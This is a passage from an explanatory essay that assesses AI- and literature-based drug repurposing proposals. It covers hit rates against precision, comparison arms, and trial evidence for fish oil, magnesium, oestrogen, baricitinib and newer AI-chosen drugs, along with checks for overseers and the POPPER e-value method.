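Other laboratories have studied ripasudil and the retina. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* reports that the drug suppressed genes involved in scarring in the same type of cell. The result is another reason to study the drug in macular degeneration, but it does not replicate Robin's finding because it concerns scarring rather than engulfing.

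The table gives the counts for the cases that have them. "Positive" means the candidate did what the proposal predicted in the test the researchers used.

| Case | Proposed | Who chose what to test | Tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorpromazine in mice | A long ranked list | Researchers | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 drug pairs, first round | 12 | No selection | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-4 drug pairs, second round | 4 | No selection | 4 | 3 |
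| AI co-scientist, leukaemia | Unknown | Experts | 5 | 3 |
| AI co-scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets | No selection | 3 | 2 |
| Peltz, liver fibrosis | 2 targets | Peltz | 2 | 0 |
| Robin, first round | 30 | Top of an AI ranking | 5 or 10 | At least 1 |
| Robin, second round | Unknown | Unclear | 10 | At least 1 |

### Why a hit rate is not the system's precision

Suppose a system proposes 30 drugs, experts choose five to test, and three of those work. The hit rate is 60 percent, but the system's precision is the share of all 30 that would work. Because nobody has tested the other 25, precision could be anywhere from 10 percent (3 of 30), if none of them would work, to 93 percent (28 of 30), if all of them would.

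The true rate is probably nearer the lower end, because experts try to choose the proposals most likely to succeed. If 27 of the 30 proposals were worthless and the experts spotted the three good ones, the success was mostly due to their judgment. The 60 percent would then measure how well experts do when choosing from a machine's proposals. That figure may reasonably matter to a laboratory with similar experts, but a doctor or funder who reads the machine's raw output should expect a lower success rate.

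Experts can also influence selection indirectly. Robin's ranking was automatic, but the ranking model followed instructions that another model, Google's Gemini, had generated from experts' choices between pairs of Robin's proposals. On average, 7.25 of the ranking model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. Even so, AACR describes the choice of what to test as relying on experts' judgement.

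It is unclear how much such judgement adds. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of proposals twice, the experts made the same choice 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The language model repeated its choice 88 percent of the time, though consistent choices aren't necessarily accurate. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, but experts who change their minds this often can't be filtering very precisely, at least between proposals that all look reasonable.

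A laboratory with the budget to test ten of 30 proposals could, at little extra cost, let experts choose five and draw the other five at random. The random five would give an unbiased estimate of the system's precision, and the difference in success rates between the two groups would show what the experts contributed. An estimate from five tests would be rough, though. If three succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 23 to 88 percent.

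Choosing which proposals to test will matter more as proposals take less time to produce. AACR reports that Robin's developers estimate it cut the time needed to reach an idea ready for testing from more than 300 hours to less than two. The cells still take as long to grow, so an increasing share of proposals will never be tested in a laboratory.

### What a comparison arm would show

Even a system's true precision means little without knowing how easy the test is to pass. If half of all approved drugs pass, a system whose proposals pass half the time has done no better than picking approved drugs at random. Five of the 12 breast cancer pairs had positive scores, but Abdel-Rehim and colleagues did not test random pairs of similar drugs, so five may be more or fewer than chance would produce.

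A comparison arm is a second group of candidates that go through the same test. Random candidates show how hard the test is to pass, but a system may easily beat random drugs and still do worse than a good specialist. Testing candidates that an expert chose without the system shows whether the system improves on what the laboratory would have done anyway.

The fibrosis experiment is the only one of these cases that also tested an expert's suggestions. Two of the co-scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but five targets are too few to learn much from. If it made no difference who had suggested a target, there would still be a 30% chance that both successes were among the co-scientist's three.

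His choices may also have been a weak standard. Google DeepMind says he picked targets with a notable presence in the fibrosis literature, and one of them had experimental support because EZH2 blockers had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse. But a panel of specialists trying to beat the co-scientist might have set a higher standard than one person's two choices. He had also helped the co-scientist by narrowing the question to epigenomic changes. Several of the researchers work for Google's parent company, which is another reason to have the test repeated independently.

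A convincing test would need more candidates. If half of the machine's proposals succeed and one in five of the expert's do, a standard calculation gives about 40 candidates in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The person running the test should not know who proposed each drug, every candidate should get the same range of doses, and the team should publish the failures. That is a lot of work for one laboratory, although automated equipment already handles far more compounds. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that also discusses the GPT-4 drug pairs, notes that there have been few comparisons of machine-made hypotheses with those of experts.

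Ordinary drug screening is a starting point for a random arm. A screen tests many compounds without an argument for each, so its hit rate shows how often compounds pass when machine reasoning did not select them. Schreiter and colleagues screened compounds for their effect on the retinal function that Robin set out to improve. They used cells grown from human stem cells and fed them fragments of light-sensing cells, as Robin had recommended. The screen identified the antibiotic ramoplanin, which also repaired the defect in cells with an inherited form of blindness. Testing Robin's drugs in the same assay would show whether they do better than the screened compounds.

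### From the laboratory to patients

Most of these experiments tested only part of the proposed connection. Robin's argument links ripasudil (A) to macular degeneration (C) through engulfing (B). The cell experiments showed that A raises B, but the evidence linking B to C is still the observation that patients' cells engulf less. The argument therefore has the same form as Swanson's about fish oil, though the experiments strengthened its first premise. If poor engulfing is a result of the disease and not a cause, ripasudil could pass every test of this kind without improving anyone's sight. If the drug also causes harm by a second route, it could even raise engulfing while making sight worse (the surrogate paradox).

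The liver organoids resemble the disease more closely because collagen forms the scars in a liver. But the researchers added each drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so they tested whether the drug prevents scarring. Patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed, and removing scars may be a different problem from preventing them. The organoids also had no immune cells, which Guan and colleagues say play an important part in many liver diseases.

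Dose is another obstacle. The researchers used the highest concentration of each retinal drug they found in the literature, which was 100 micromolar for ripasudil. Patients take ripasudil as eye drops to lower the pressure inside the eye. Tests on cells in a dish cannot show whether enough of the drug would reach the retina at the back of the eye, or whether the retina would tolerate it for years.

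Researchers can study some of these questions in animals, since a mouse has a liver, kidneys and an immune system. But *Generation of dual mouse models of retinal degeneration* reports that no single mouse model fully reproduces human macular degeneration, partly because the human disease develops slowly. Results from mice and human cells can also conflict, as they did for EZH2. The mouse results may not apply to people, or the organoids may lack something the drug needs to work, and only a trial in patients could settle the question.

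In 2024, Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues reviewed 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of those tested in animals, half went on to a study in people, 40 percent reached a randomised trial and 5 percent won regulatory approval. Research on some of the others ran out of money or was still under way, so they were not necessarily all useless. Results for liver fibrosis have been especially discouraging. Guan and colleagues write that many drugs with promising laboratory results failed in trials because they were unsafe or did not work, which they blame on the poor quality of earlier laboratory models.

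Approved drugs such as vorinostat and ripasudil have an advantage because doctors already know a good deal about their side effects, but that knowledge may not carry over to a new use. People with advanced cancer may accept risks from vorinostat that would be unreasonable for someone with mild liver scarring, who might have to take it for decades. According to Nature Asia, Robin's developers say its candidates still need further preclinical tests and then clinical trials.

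## Clinical trials of proposed connections

A randomised trial tests the whole of a proposed connection. If patients who take a drug do better than similar patients who take a placebo, the drug probably helps, whether or not the linking term explains why. Few of the field's proposals have been tested this way. Those that have include its most famous successes, whose trial results are weaker than their reputation suggests.

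### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People usually cite *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo and colleagues, February 1989) as confirming Swanson's idea. The trial randomly assigned 32 people to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. Some had primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. The researchers measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers at room temperature and in water baths as cold as 10°C, and timed how long the flow took to stop.

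Before treatment, the researchers could trigger an attack in 11 patients with primary Raynaud's in the fish oil group. In five of them, they could not do so at the 6-week or 12-week visit. The same was true of one of nine patients on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but the usual exact test for such small numbers gives about 0.16. They may have used a one-sided test with no correction for small numbers, which gives 0.05.

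The other reported results also favour fish oil. In the coldest bath, finger blood pressure in primary Raynaud's was 32 mmHg higher with fish oil than with olive oil (p = 0.02). Across the whole fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 (p = 0.04). But with two measurements at five temperatures on several visits, there were many opportunities for a p-value to fall below 0.05 by chance. These are also all laboratory measurements, which don't show whether patients would have fewer attacks in everyday cold weather.

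DiGiacomo and colleagues concluded that fish oil helps in primary but not secondary Raynaud's. The evidence on secondary Raynaud's is also weak, since at most 12 of the 32 patients could have had that form.

The trial also cannot show which part of Swanson's argument was right, even though it is evidence that fish oil may help with Raynaud's syndrome. His 1986 paper linked the two through blood viscosity, platelets and the readiness of blood vessels to constrict. The third link is close to the rationale for the trial, which was that fish oil affects how vessels respond when tissue is short of blood. But higher pressure in a cold finger could come from thinner blood, less sticky platelets or more relaxed vessels.

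Twenty years later, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials. Three tested essential fatty acids, a category that includes plant oils such as evening primrose as well as fish oil. The review found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, and described most of the 20 trials as negative, of poor quality and dating from before 1990.

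The fish oil hypothesis is more fairly described as promising than proven, although accounts of literature-based discovery often state that trials proved it, and Swanson put "verification" in the title of his 1989 letter. Even if fish oil works as well as it seemed to in 1989, a trial would need about 26 patients with primary Raynaud's in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. DiGiacomo and colleagues had 11 in one group and nine in the other. Detecting a smaller benefit would take hundreds of patients, and there is little commercial reason to pay for such a trial because fish oil is cheap and nobody can patent it.

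### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second proposal, from 1988, was that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine. It has had far more testing than his first. Two 1996 trials in the same journal are useful to compare because they were similar in most respects but had conflicting results.

In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), Peikert and colleagues gave 81 adults 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last four weeks, attacks had fallen by 41.6 percent on magnesium and 15.8 percent on placebo. The patients had averaged 3.6 attacks a month, so magnesium prevented roughly one more attack a month than the placebo did. The remaining attacks were not significantly shorter or milder.

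*Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), by Pfaffenrath and colleagues, used a different target, counting a patient as a responder if the intensity or duration of attacks fell by at least half. The researchers planned to enroll 150 patients and to check the results after about the first 60. At that check, they found that ten of 35 patients on magnesium (28.6 percent) and ten of 34 on placebo (29.4 percent) had responded, and stopped the trial. They saw no benefit in the number of attacks either.

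Stopping was reasonable under the trial's plan, but 69 patients were too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent interval for the difference in responders runs from about 22 percentage points in favour of placebo to 21 in favour of magnesium. The trial therefore showed no sign of a worthwhile effect but does not rule one out.

One explanation favourable to magnesium is that Pfaffenrath's patients took a poorly absorbed salt, an aspartate. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) suggests this, pointing out that nearly half of them had side effects, mostly loose stools. That is possible, but the same review lists aspartate among the organic salts, which it describes as better absorbed than magnesium oxide, and several of the trials it counts as successes used the oxide. Patients who get loose stools may also guess that they are not taking a placebo, which could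 make magnesium look better than it is in any of these trials.

The third trial, *Oral magnesium oxide prophylaxis of frequent migrainous headache in children* (2003), by Wang and colleagues, enrolled 118 children in California, of whom 86 finished. Headache days fell significantly over 16 weeks on magnesium (p = 0.0037) but not on placebo (p = 0.086). These separate results do not show that magnesium worked better than placebo. That requires comparing the two groups directly, and their rates of decline were almost the same (p = 0.88). Headaches were less severe on magnesium. Wang and colleagues concluded that the trial had not settled whether magnesium works.

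Dominguez and colleagues nevertheless report that magnesium "significantly reduced the number of headache days" in these children, and count the trial among the seven of eight prevention trials with favourable results. Two more of the seven compared magnesium with valproate, an established migraine drug, and had no placebo-only group. All the groups improved, but most people who enter a migraine trial do, partly because they join when their headaches are bad. A program that extracts "magnesium reduces headache days" from this review would cite it accurately but repeat its mistake.

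Pooling the trials has not ended the disagreement. *Effects of Intravenous and Oral Magnesium on Reducing Migraine* combined ten trials of oral magnesium and, according to Dominguez and colleagues, found an odds ratio of 0.20 for attack frequency, where 1 would mean no effect. That is a very large benefit, but in some of those trials patients took magnesium together with other substances. A 2019 review of six trials found insufficient evidence to say whether magnesium works in adults. A 2024 analysis of three trials found fewer attacks with magnesium, but with large differences between the trials.

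*Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent analysis, estimates that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month in adults. The 95 percent interval runs from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more, so the benefit could be zero, or twice what they had defined in advance as worthwhile. They also found a significant fall in severity, of 3.56 points on a 10-point scale. I am cautious about that number because the interval runs from half a point to six and a half, and neither Peikert's trial nor Pfaffenrath's found a clear effect on severity.

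These trials don't quite test what Swanson proposed. If low magnesium causes some people's migraines, supplements should help those people and do little for the rest. The 1996 and 2003 trials selected patients by their headaches, so any benefit to a deficient minority would be diluted in the overall results. Dominguez and colleagues describe a study in which 40 people received intravenous magnesium during an attack. Relief lasted at least a day in 86 percent of those with low blood magnesium and in 16 percent of the others. The study had no placebo group, but people who differed only in a blood test would be expected to respond equally to a placebo, so the difference is a good reason to repeat the study with a control group and with tablets.

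*Updated Canadian Headache Society Migraine Prevention Guideline with Systematic Review and Meta-analysis* (Medrea, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) includes magnesium citrate among the options for patients who want few side effects. It gives magnesium citrate a strong recommendation, carried over from 2012, based on low-quality evidence. The guideline defines this rating to mean that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks for most patients, but that further research has a good chance of changing the advice. A US guideline reproduced in Guideline Central's *Management of Headache* gives magnesium a weak recommendation.

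The newest American guideline, from August 2026, does not appear to recommend magnesium. *American Academy of Neurology, American Headache Society Issue Updated Guideline on Migraine* (Meglio, 2026) lists the treatments, and magnesium is not among them. However, the guideline is about drugs, so the panel may never have considered a supplement. Recommending something this cheap and safe takes little evidence, so a recommendation would show that magnesium is worth trying but not that Swanson was right.

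### Oestrogen, indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease

In 1996 Smalheiser and Swanson published two short pieces in *Neurology*, one on oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease and the other on indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the same disease. Both pairs later joined the standard set of discoveries that programs try to reproduce. Neither pair was proposed as a treatment, so scoring them against the trials is a mistake, though an easy one to make.

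Other researchers had already connected both indomethacin and oestrogen to Alzheimer's disease. *Clinical trial of indomethacin in Alzheimer's disease* (Rogers, Kirby and colleagues, 1993) reports a six-month placebo-controlled trial in which patients on indomethacin improved by 1.3 percent on a set of cognitive tests, while those on placebo declined by 8.4 percent. Rogers and colleagues warned that the trial was small and that the drug had caused adverse reactions. Several groups had also reported that women who took oestrogen after the menopause developed Alzheimer's less often. Johns Hopkins' *Estrogen Use May Reduce Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (1997) describes one such study, which found a 54 percent lower risk and was presented as adding to earlier evidence.

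Smalheiser and Swanson therefore ran closed searches with Arrowsmith to see what might explain each reported link. They listed possible mechanisms for oestrogen, including its antioxidant action. They also suggested that indomethacin might make patients worse in one way while helping them in another, because it may weaken signalling by acetylcholine, a chemical messenger already in short supply in Alzheimer's.

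The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study was the large trial of oestrogen, in women aged 65 and over. Among the 4,532 women in its first part, 40 of those who took oestrogen with a progestin developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on placebo. That is about 23 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. In the second part, which tested oestrogen alone in 2,947 women who had had a hysterectomy, the counts were 28 and 19, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier trial of 120 women who already had Alzheimer's, taking oestrogen for a year did not slow the disease.

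Many of the women in the observational studies had started oestrogen around the menopause, and some researchers still think it might protect the brain if women begin early. Confounding more likely explains much of the 54 percent, since the women who took hormones were on average healthier and better educated than those who did not. The trials did not test the mechanisms, and oestrogen may well be an antioxidant in the brain. But a closed search returns plausible mechanisms for whatever pair the user supplies, even when the link between them is spurious. SemRep's relations give 331 linking terms for Alzheimer's and oestrogen, yet the hormone did not protect the women in the trials.

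Later evidence on indomethacin is limited. In a Dutch trial, 51 patients with Alzheimer's disease took indomethacin or a placebo for a year. The indomethacin group declined slightly less, but the difference was not significant. In larger trials of related drugs, naproxen and rofecoxib did not slow the disease in 351 patients, and naproxen and celecoxib did not prevent it in about 2,500 older people with a family history. These results count against anti-inflammatory drugs as a treatment, but Smalheiser and Swanson's warning was about indomethacin specifically. Patients did not decline faster on indomethacin in either of the two small trials of that drug, so I would call the warning unsupported, though it has hardly been tested.

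### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The strongest case for a machine-made proposal comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 4 February 2020, Richardson and colleagues suggested in a letter to *The Lancet* that baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, might help people infected with the virus. They had used a knowledge graph built by the London company BenevolentAI. The graph is a large network of drugs, proteins and diseases, with many of its links extracted from papers by machine learning.

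The argument fits the ABC model. A protein called AAK1 helps control a process that many viruses use to enter cells, and baricitinib blocks AAK1, so baricitinib might keep the virus out of lung cells. The graph contained 378 AAK1 inhibitors. Of these, 47 were approved drugs and six bound the protein strongly. Several of those six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. The scientists chose baricitinib because patients could tolerate a dose that should be enough to block AAK1.

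Three large trials followed. In ACTT-2, 1,033 hospital patients all received the antiviral remdesivir, and those who also took baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight. COV-BARRIER, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of preventing patients from getting worse, but 8 percent of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13 percent on placebo. In the largest, the British RECOVERY trial, 12 percent of 4,148 patients on baricitinib died, compared with 14 percent of 4,008 without it. Baricitinib saved about one life for every 80 people treated, most of whom were already taking a steroid. When the RECOVERY team combined nine trials, baricitinib and similar drugs reduced deaths by about a fifth. US regulators approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in May 2022.

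Baricitinib helped patients, as proposed, but probably not for the reason given. It mainly blocks JAK enzymes, which pass on inflammatory signals, so doctors prescribe it for arthritis. Severe COVID-19 is largely a disease of excessive inflammation. When researchers gave baricitinib to infected macaques, the animals' lungs were less inflamed, but they shed as much virus as untreated animals. Tofacitinib, which also blocks JAK enzymes but has little effect on AAK1, reduced deaths and respiratory failure in a trial of 289 patients. So did tocilizumab, which acts on inflammation by a different route, in the RECOVERY trial.

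Later in February 2020, some of the same scientists published a second letter that gave the anti-inflammatory effect as much weight as the antiviral one. Doctors in Wuhan had the anti-inflammatory idea without using a knowledge graph, and that same month they began a small trial of ruxolitinib, another JAK inhibitor. Ruxolitinib then failed in a larger trial, where 12 percent of patients in each group died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. Picking the right JAK inhibitor therefore had some value, although part of it may have been luck.

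A scientist who believed the AAK1 argument would have given baricitinib as early as possible, to stop the virus from spreading through the lungs, and would have looked next at other AAK1 inhibitors. The trials instead suggest treating patients later and looking next at other anti-inflammatory drugs.

### How other machine-proposed COVID-19 drugs fared

Baricitinib was one of a great many proposals. In 2020, research groups around the world published computer-ranked lists of existing drugs, often dozens of drugs long, and nobody kept a register of the proposals. Most of them were never tested in a trial of any size.

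Two other drugs identified by computer as possible COVID-19 treatments also reached clinical trials. A European consortium called Exscalate4CoV used supercomputers to simulate how hundreds of thousands of molecules would fit the virus's proteins, and picked out raloxifene, an osteoporosis drug. The Italian trial of raloxifene stopped early with about 60 patients, too few to show whether it worked. Beck and colleagues used a neural network to predict which antiviral drugs would bind to the virus's main protease, and atazanavir, an HIV drug, ranked first. A trial of atazanavir in Brazilian hospitals found no benefit. These cases are only loosely comparable to baricitinib because neither system worked from the literature as Swanson did.

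One success, one failure and one trial that was too small are not enough to calculate a meaningful success rate. A more useful figure is how often any treatment succeeded once doctors thought it good enough for a large trial. When RECOVERY published its baricitinib results in 2022, it already had results for ten other treatments, all proposed by people through ordinary means. Dexamethasone, tocilizumab and a pair of antibodies had saved lives, at least in some patients. The other seven, including hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin and convalescent plasma, had not. Since three in ten treatments succeeded after passing that much scrutiny, one good result for a machine's proposal is not surprising.

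Success in cells was also a poor guide to success in patients. Many existing drugs stopped the virus in a dish, but in 2021 Tummino and colleagues reported that a good share of them, including hydroxychloroquine, did so by disrupting how cells process fats. That effect appears at concentrations that would harm patients.

### Trials of newer AI proposals

A company's record should include its failures. BenevolentAI's next test was of BEN-2293, a new drug it had designed to block an eczema target chosen using its graph. In April 2023 the company announced that the drug had been no better than placebo at reducing itch or inflammation in a trial of 91 patients. Nearly every talk about AI and drug repurposing mentions baricitinib, but few mention BEN-2293.

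The US company Recursion also had disappointing results with REC-994, an old compound. Software that compares images of cells had identified it as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, the drug was safe, and scans showed a possible benefit at the higher dose. That possible benefit did not last when patients continued treatment, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

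The most encouraging result of that year came from Insilico Medicine, which had used its software to propose that blocking a protein called TNIK would slow idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company tested this proposed connection with a new drug, rentosertib, rather than a repurposed one. The 12-week trial enrolled 71 patients in China. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. However, each group had only about 18 people, the trial mainly tested safety, and lung volume is a surrogate marker. A longer trial is needed to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

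At the other extreme, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania reported on a single patient in 2025. He had a rare immune disorder, idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, and was close to entering a hospice. A machine-learning tool that scores thousands of existing drugs had ranked adalimumab, an arthritis treatment, first for his disease. By the time of the report, he had taken it and been in remission for almost two years. He had been so ill that his improvement is hard to attribute to chance. But this is only one patient, and similar cases in which the top-ranked drug failed are unlikely to be published.

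Jayatunga and colleagues came closest to measuring a success rate. They counted the molecules from AI-focused companies that had finished trials by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, better than the industry's usual record. In phase II, which looks for the first signs that a drug works, four of ten succeeded. That is about average for the industry, though with ten molecules the true rate could be anywhere from 17 to 69 percent. Most of these were new molecules, so the count is weak evidence about literature-based discovery, but it does suggest that drugs chosen with AI are not yet much more likely to work in patients.

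### Why the famous cases overstate the success rate

| Claim | Best trial evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil relieves Raynaud's | One trial of 32 patients; attacks prevented in 5 of 11 on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil | Promising in primary Raynaud's, not proved |
| Magnesium prevents migraine | Small trials that disagree; pooled estimate of 0.82 fewer attacks a month, which could be zero | Possibly true; cheap enough to try |
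| Oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's by certain mechanisms | 40 cases of probable dementia on oestrogen with progestin, 21 on placebo | No protection for women over 65; mechanisms untested |
| Indomethacin may harm people with Alzheimer's | Two small trials, no faster decline in either | Unsupported, hardly tested |
| Baricitinib treats COVID-19 by keeping the virus out of cells | 12 percent died with it, 14 percent without it, among 8,156 patients | Useful drug, probably the wrong mechanism |
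| Raloxifene treats COVID-19 | One trial, stopped early | Unknown |
| Atazanavir treats COVID-19 | One trial, no benefit | Probably false |
| REC-994 treats cavernous malformations | 62 patients; early hint of benefit did not last | Probably false |
| Blocking TNIK slows lung fibrosis | 71 patients; better lung volume at 12 weeks | Promising, not proved |

Of the nine proposals in the table, only baricitinib has clear evidence that patients do better. One in nine should not be read as the success rate, because the proposals are not a representative sample. The first five rows were included because they are famous, and the others because someone funded a trial. Both criteria favour proposals that looked good to people, and the table leaves out the thousands that nobody followed up.

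How well known a proposal becomes also depends on the result of its trial. Suppose that 100 proposals each get one small trial and that ten of them are true. A trial about the size of DiGiacomo's might detect a real benefit 30 percent of the time and would find a significant benefit from a useless treatment 2.5 percent of the time. On average, trials would show a significant benefit for three true proposals and about two false ones. Reviewers would have five apparently confirmed discoveries to cite, two of them false, and a reader who knew only those five would think that the method never fails. The true ones would also look more effective than they are, because only a large measured benefit reaches significance in so few patients, and part of that benefit is often due to chance.

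This also affects tests that score programs on rediscovering famous cases, because a program earns credit for ranking oestrogen highly for Alzheimer's. Based on the trial evidence, a program that ranked oestrogen near the bottom of its list of ways to prevent dementia in women over 65 would have been more useful to a doctor.

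## How an overseer can check a claim before acting on it

Most proposals never reach a trial, so an overseer usually has to rely on weaker evidence. Some of the most useful checks need only a library and a few hours, so it makes sense to do them before paying for data analysis or an experiment.

### Seven checks, roughly in order of cost

An overseer can first rewrite the claim so that evidence could show it to be false. "Ripasudil is a promising candidate for macular degeneration" is compatible with almost any result. A testable version is "People with dry macular degeneration who use ripasudil drops for two years lose less sight than similar people on placebo drops", which names the patients, the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the period.

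Nusrat and Nusrat, who audited three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation, put this step first in their checklist. They then recommend choosing a direct test of the claim, working out what chance alone would produce, and setting thresholds for calling the claim supported, refuted or inconclusive. An overseer should also ask beforehand whether the data could give a clear answer either way, which the data from Kosmos's four cell lines could not do.

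Next, the overseer can open the paper behind each premise and read its methods and results. It helps to write down the species, the dose, what the researchers measured, and the size and direction of the effect, because a fluent summary can leave these out. If the citation leads to a review, the overseer can go on to the original study. The 2025 review of magnesium and migraine counted the trial in children as a success, although headaches had declined at almost the same rate on placebo.

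Kostoff's four checks cover the search for earlier statements of the idea. The same searches can also turn up evidence against it if they use phrases such as "no effect" and include trial registries, which may list trials that stopped early and never led to a paper.

Checking the chain itself requires someone who knows the drug and the disease. That person can ask whether a confounder could explain the link between B and C, or whether the disease could cause B. They can also ask whether the drug does anything else that affects the disease, and whether both premises concern the same species, dose and form of B. Doctors in the 1980s already knew that flecainide slows the electrical signal in the heart, so asking these questions could have alerted them to a possible danger before CAST, but could not have settled whether the drug would do more harm than good.

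Whoever ran the system should be able to say how many candidates it ranked, how many analyses it ran and how many it left out of the report. A correlation that chance produces once in 200 tries is impressive if the system tried only one, but worthless if it tried 2,000, because chance alone would produce about ten. If nobody kept count, it is safest to assume the search was long.

It is worth spending weeks on a null model or a comparison of patient records only after these checks, ideally with data the system has not seen and an analysis fixed in advance. If the claim survives, an experiment should test its weakest link, which is often not the easiest to test. For ripasudil, that link is the assumption that more engulfing would preserve sight.

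The costs in this table are rough guesses for a single claim.

| Check | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the claim | Minutes | Claims too vague to be wrong | Precise claims that are false |
| Open each source | Hours | Premises that the AI misread, reversed or invented | Published findings that are themselves wrong |
| Search for prior art and contrary findings | A day or two | Old ideas, and premises that other teams have contradicted | Failures that nobody published |
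| Examine the chain | A day of a specialist's time | Likely confounders, reversed causes, mismatched species or doses | Effects of the drug that nobody knows about |
| Ask how many candidates there were | An email | Lucky winners of a long search | False claims from a short search |
| Run a null model or a records check | Weeks | Patterns no stronger than chance, and benefits that do not appear in patients | Confounders that nobody recorded |
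| Experiment | Months or years | Links that disappear when someone changes A | After tests in cells or animals, failure or harm in people |

### Adding up several tests with POPPER

An agent with access to public data can run many small tests of one claim, but it may keep testing until a result looks significant. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits this risk. The system is called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them.

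POPPER tries to refute the opposite of the claim, that there is no effect. One agent proposes a test for a pattern that the data should not show if the claim is false. It sees only the names and descriptions of the columns in each dataset, so it cannot choose a test by looking at the results. A language model then rejects tests that have little to do with the claim. Another agent writes and runs the code for the remaining tests and returns a p-value for each.

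POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is false. The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.5, which fits the example below, this becomes e = 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

The e-values from successive tests multiply. If the claim is false, each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were, so the product also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 at most a tenth of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1. Similarly, if a claim passes at level α when the product reaches 1/α, at most a share α of false claims will pass. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality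 extends this guarantee to every point in the sequence, so the agent may check the product after each test and decide whether to run another.

Huang and colleagues show POPPER testing the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signal between immune cells.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
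| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

At α = 0.1 the product has to reach 10, so the claim passed. POPPER seems to have counted the failed test as a p-value of 1, since the formula gives the published total only with that value. Being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence, because a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 by itself.

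Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's performance on three sets of claims, two about genes that control immune signals and one from published research in six fields. At α = 0.1, POPPER passed 8.2 to 10.3 percent of the false claims. Its power was 58 to 64 percent, so it missed roughly four in ten true claims. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values that does not allow for optional stopping, passed 17 to 31 percent of the false claims. Without its relevance check, POPPER passed about a third of the false immune claims. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current model should design better tests.

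However, the low error rates were measured on false claims that are easy to catch. Huang and colleagues made these claims by shuffling columns of data, which destroys the relations between the columns, including any that a confounder produces. False claims in practice come with their confounders intact. For example, T cells, a type of immune cell, use both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway, so a comparison across tissues will show more of both in tissues with many T cells. The ZAP70 claim is well established, but an unrelated gene that T cells also use could pass the same test. The e-value guarantee assumes that this cannot happen.

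Nine computational biologists also tested the interleukin-2 claims, two each. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. With only nine false claims and nine true ones, though, even a large difference could have gone undetected.

Huang and colleagues warn that even when a check limits the share of false claims that pass, many of the claims that pass may still be false. At the rates they measured, passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by six or seven. If one claim in 100 is true before the check, only 6 or 7 percent of those that pass will be true.

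For long lists, they suggest e-BH, a method they did not test. An overseer with M claims ranks them by e-value and finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least M / (k × α). The top k claims pass, and on average no more than a share α of the passed claims will be false. With 100 claims and α at 0.1, ten claims can pass together if each has an e-value of at least 100, while a single claim would need 1,000 to pass alone.

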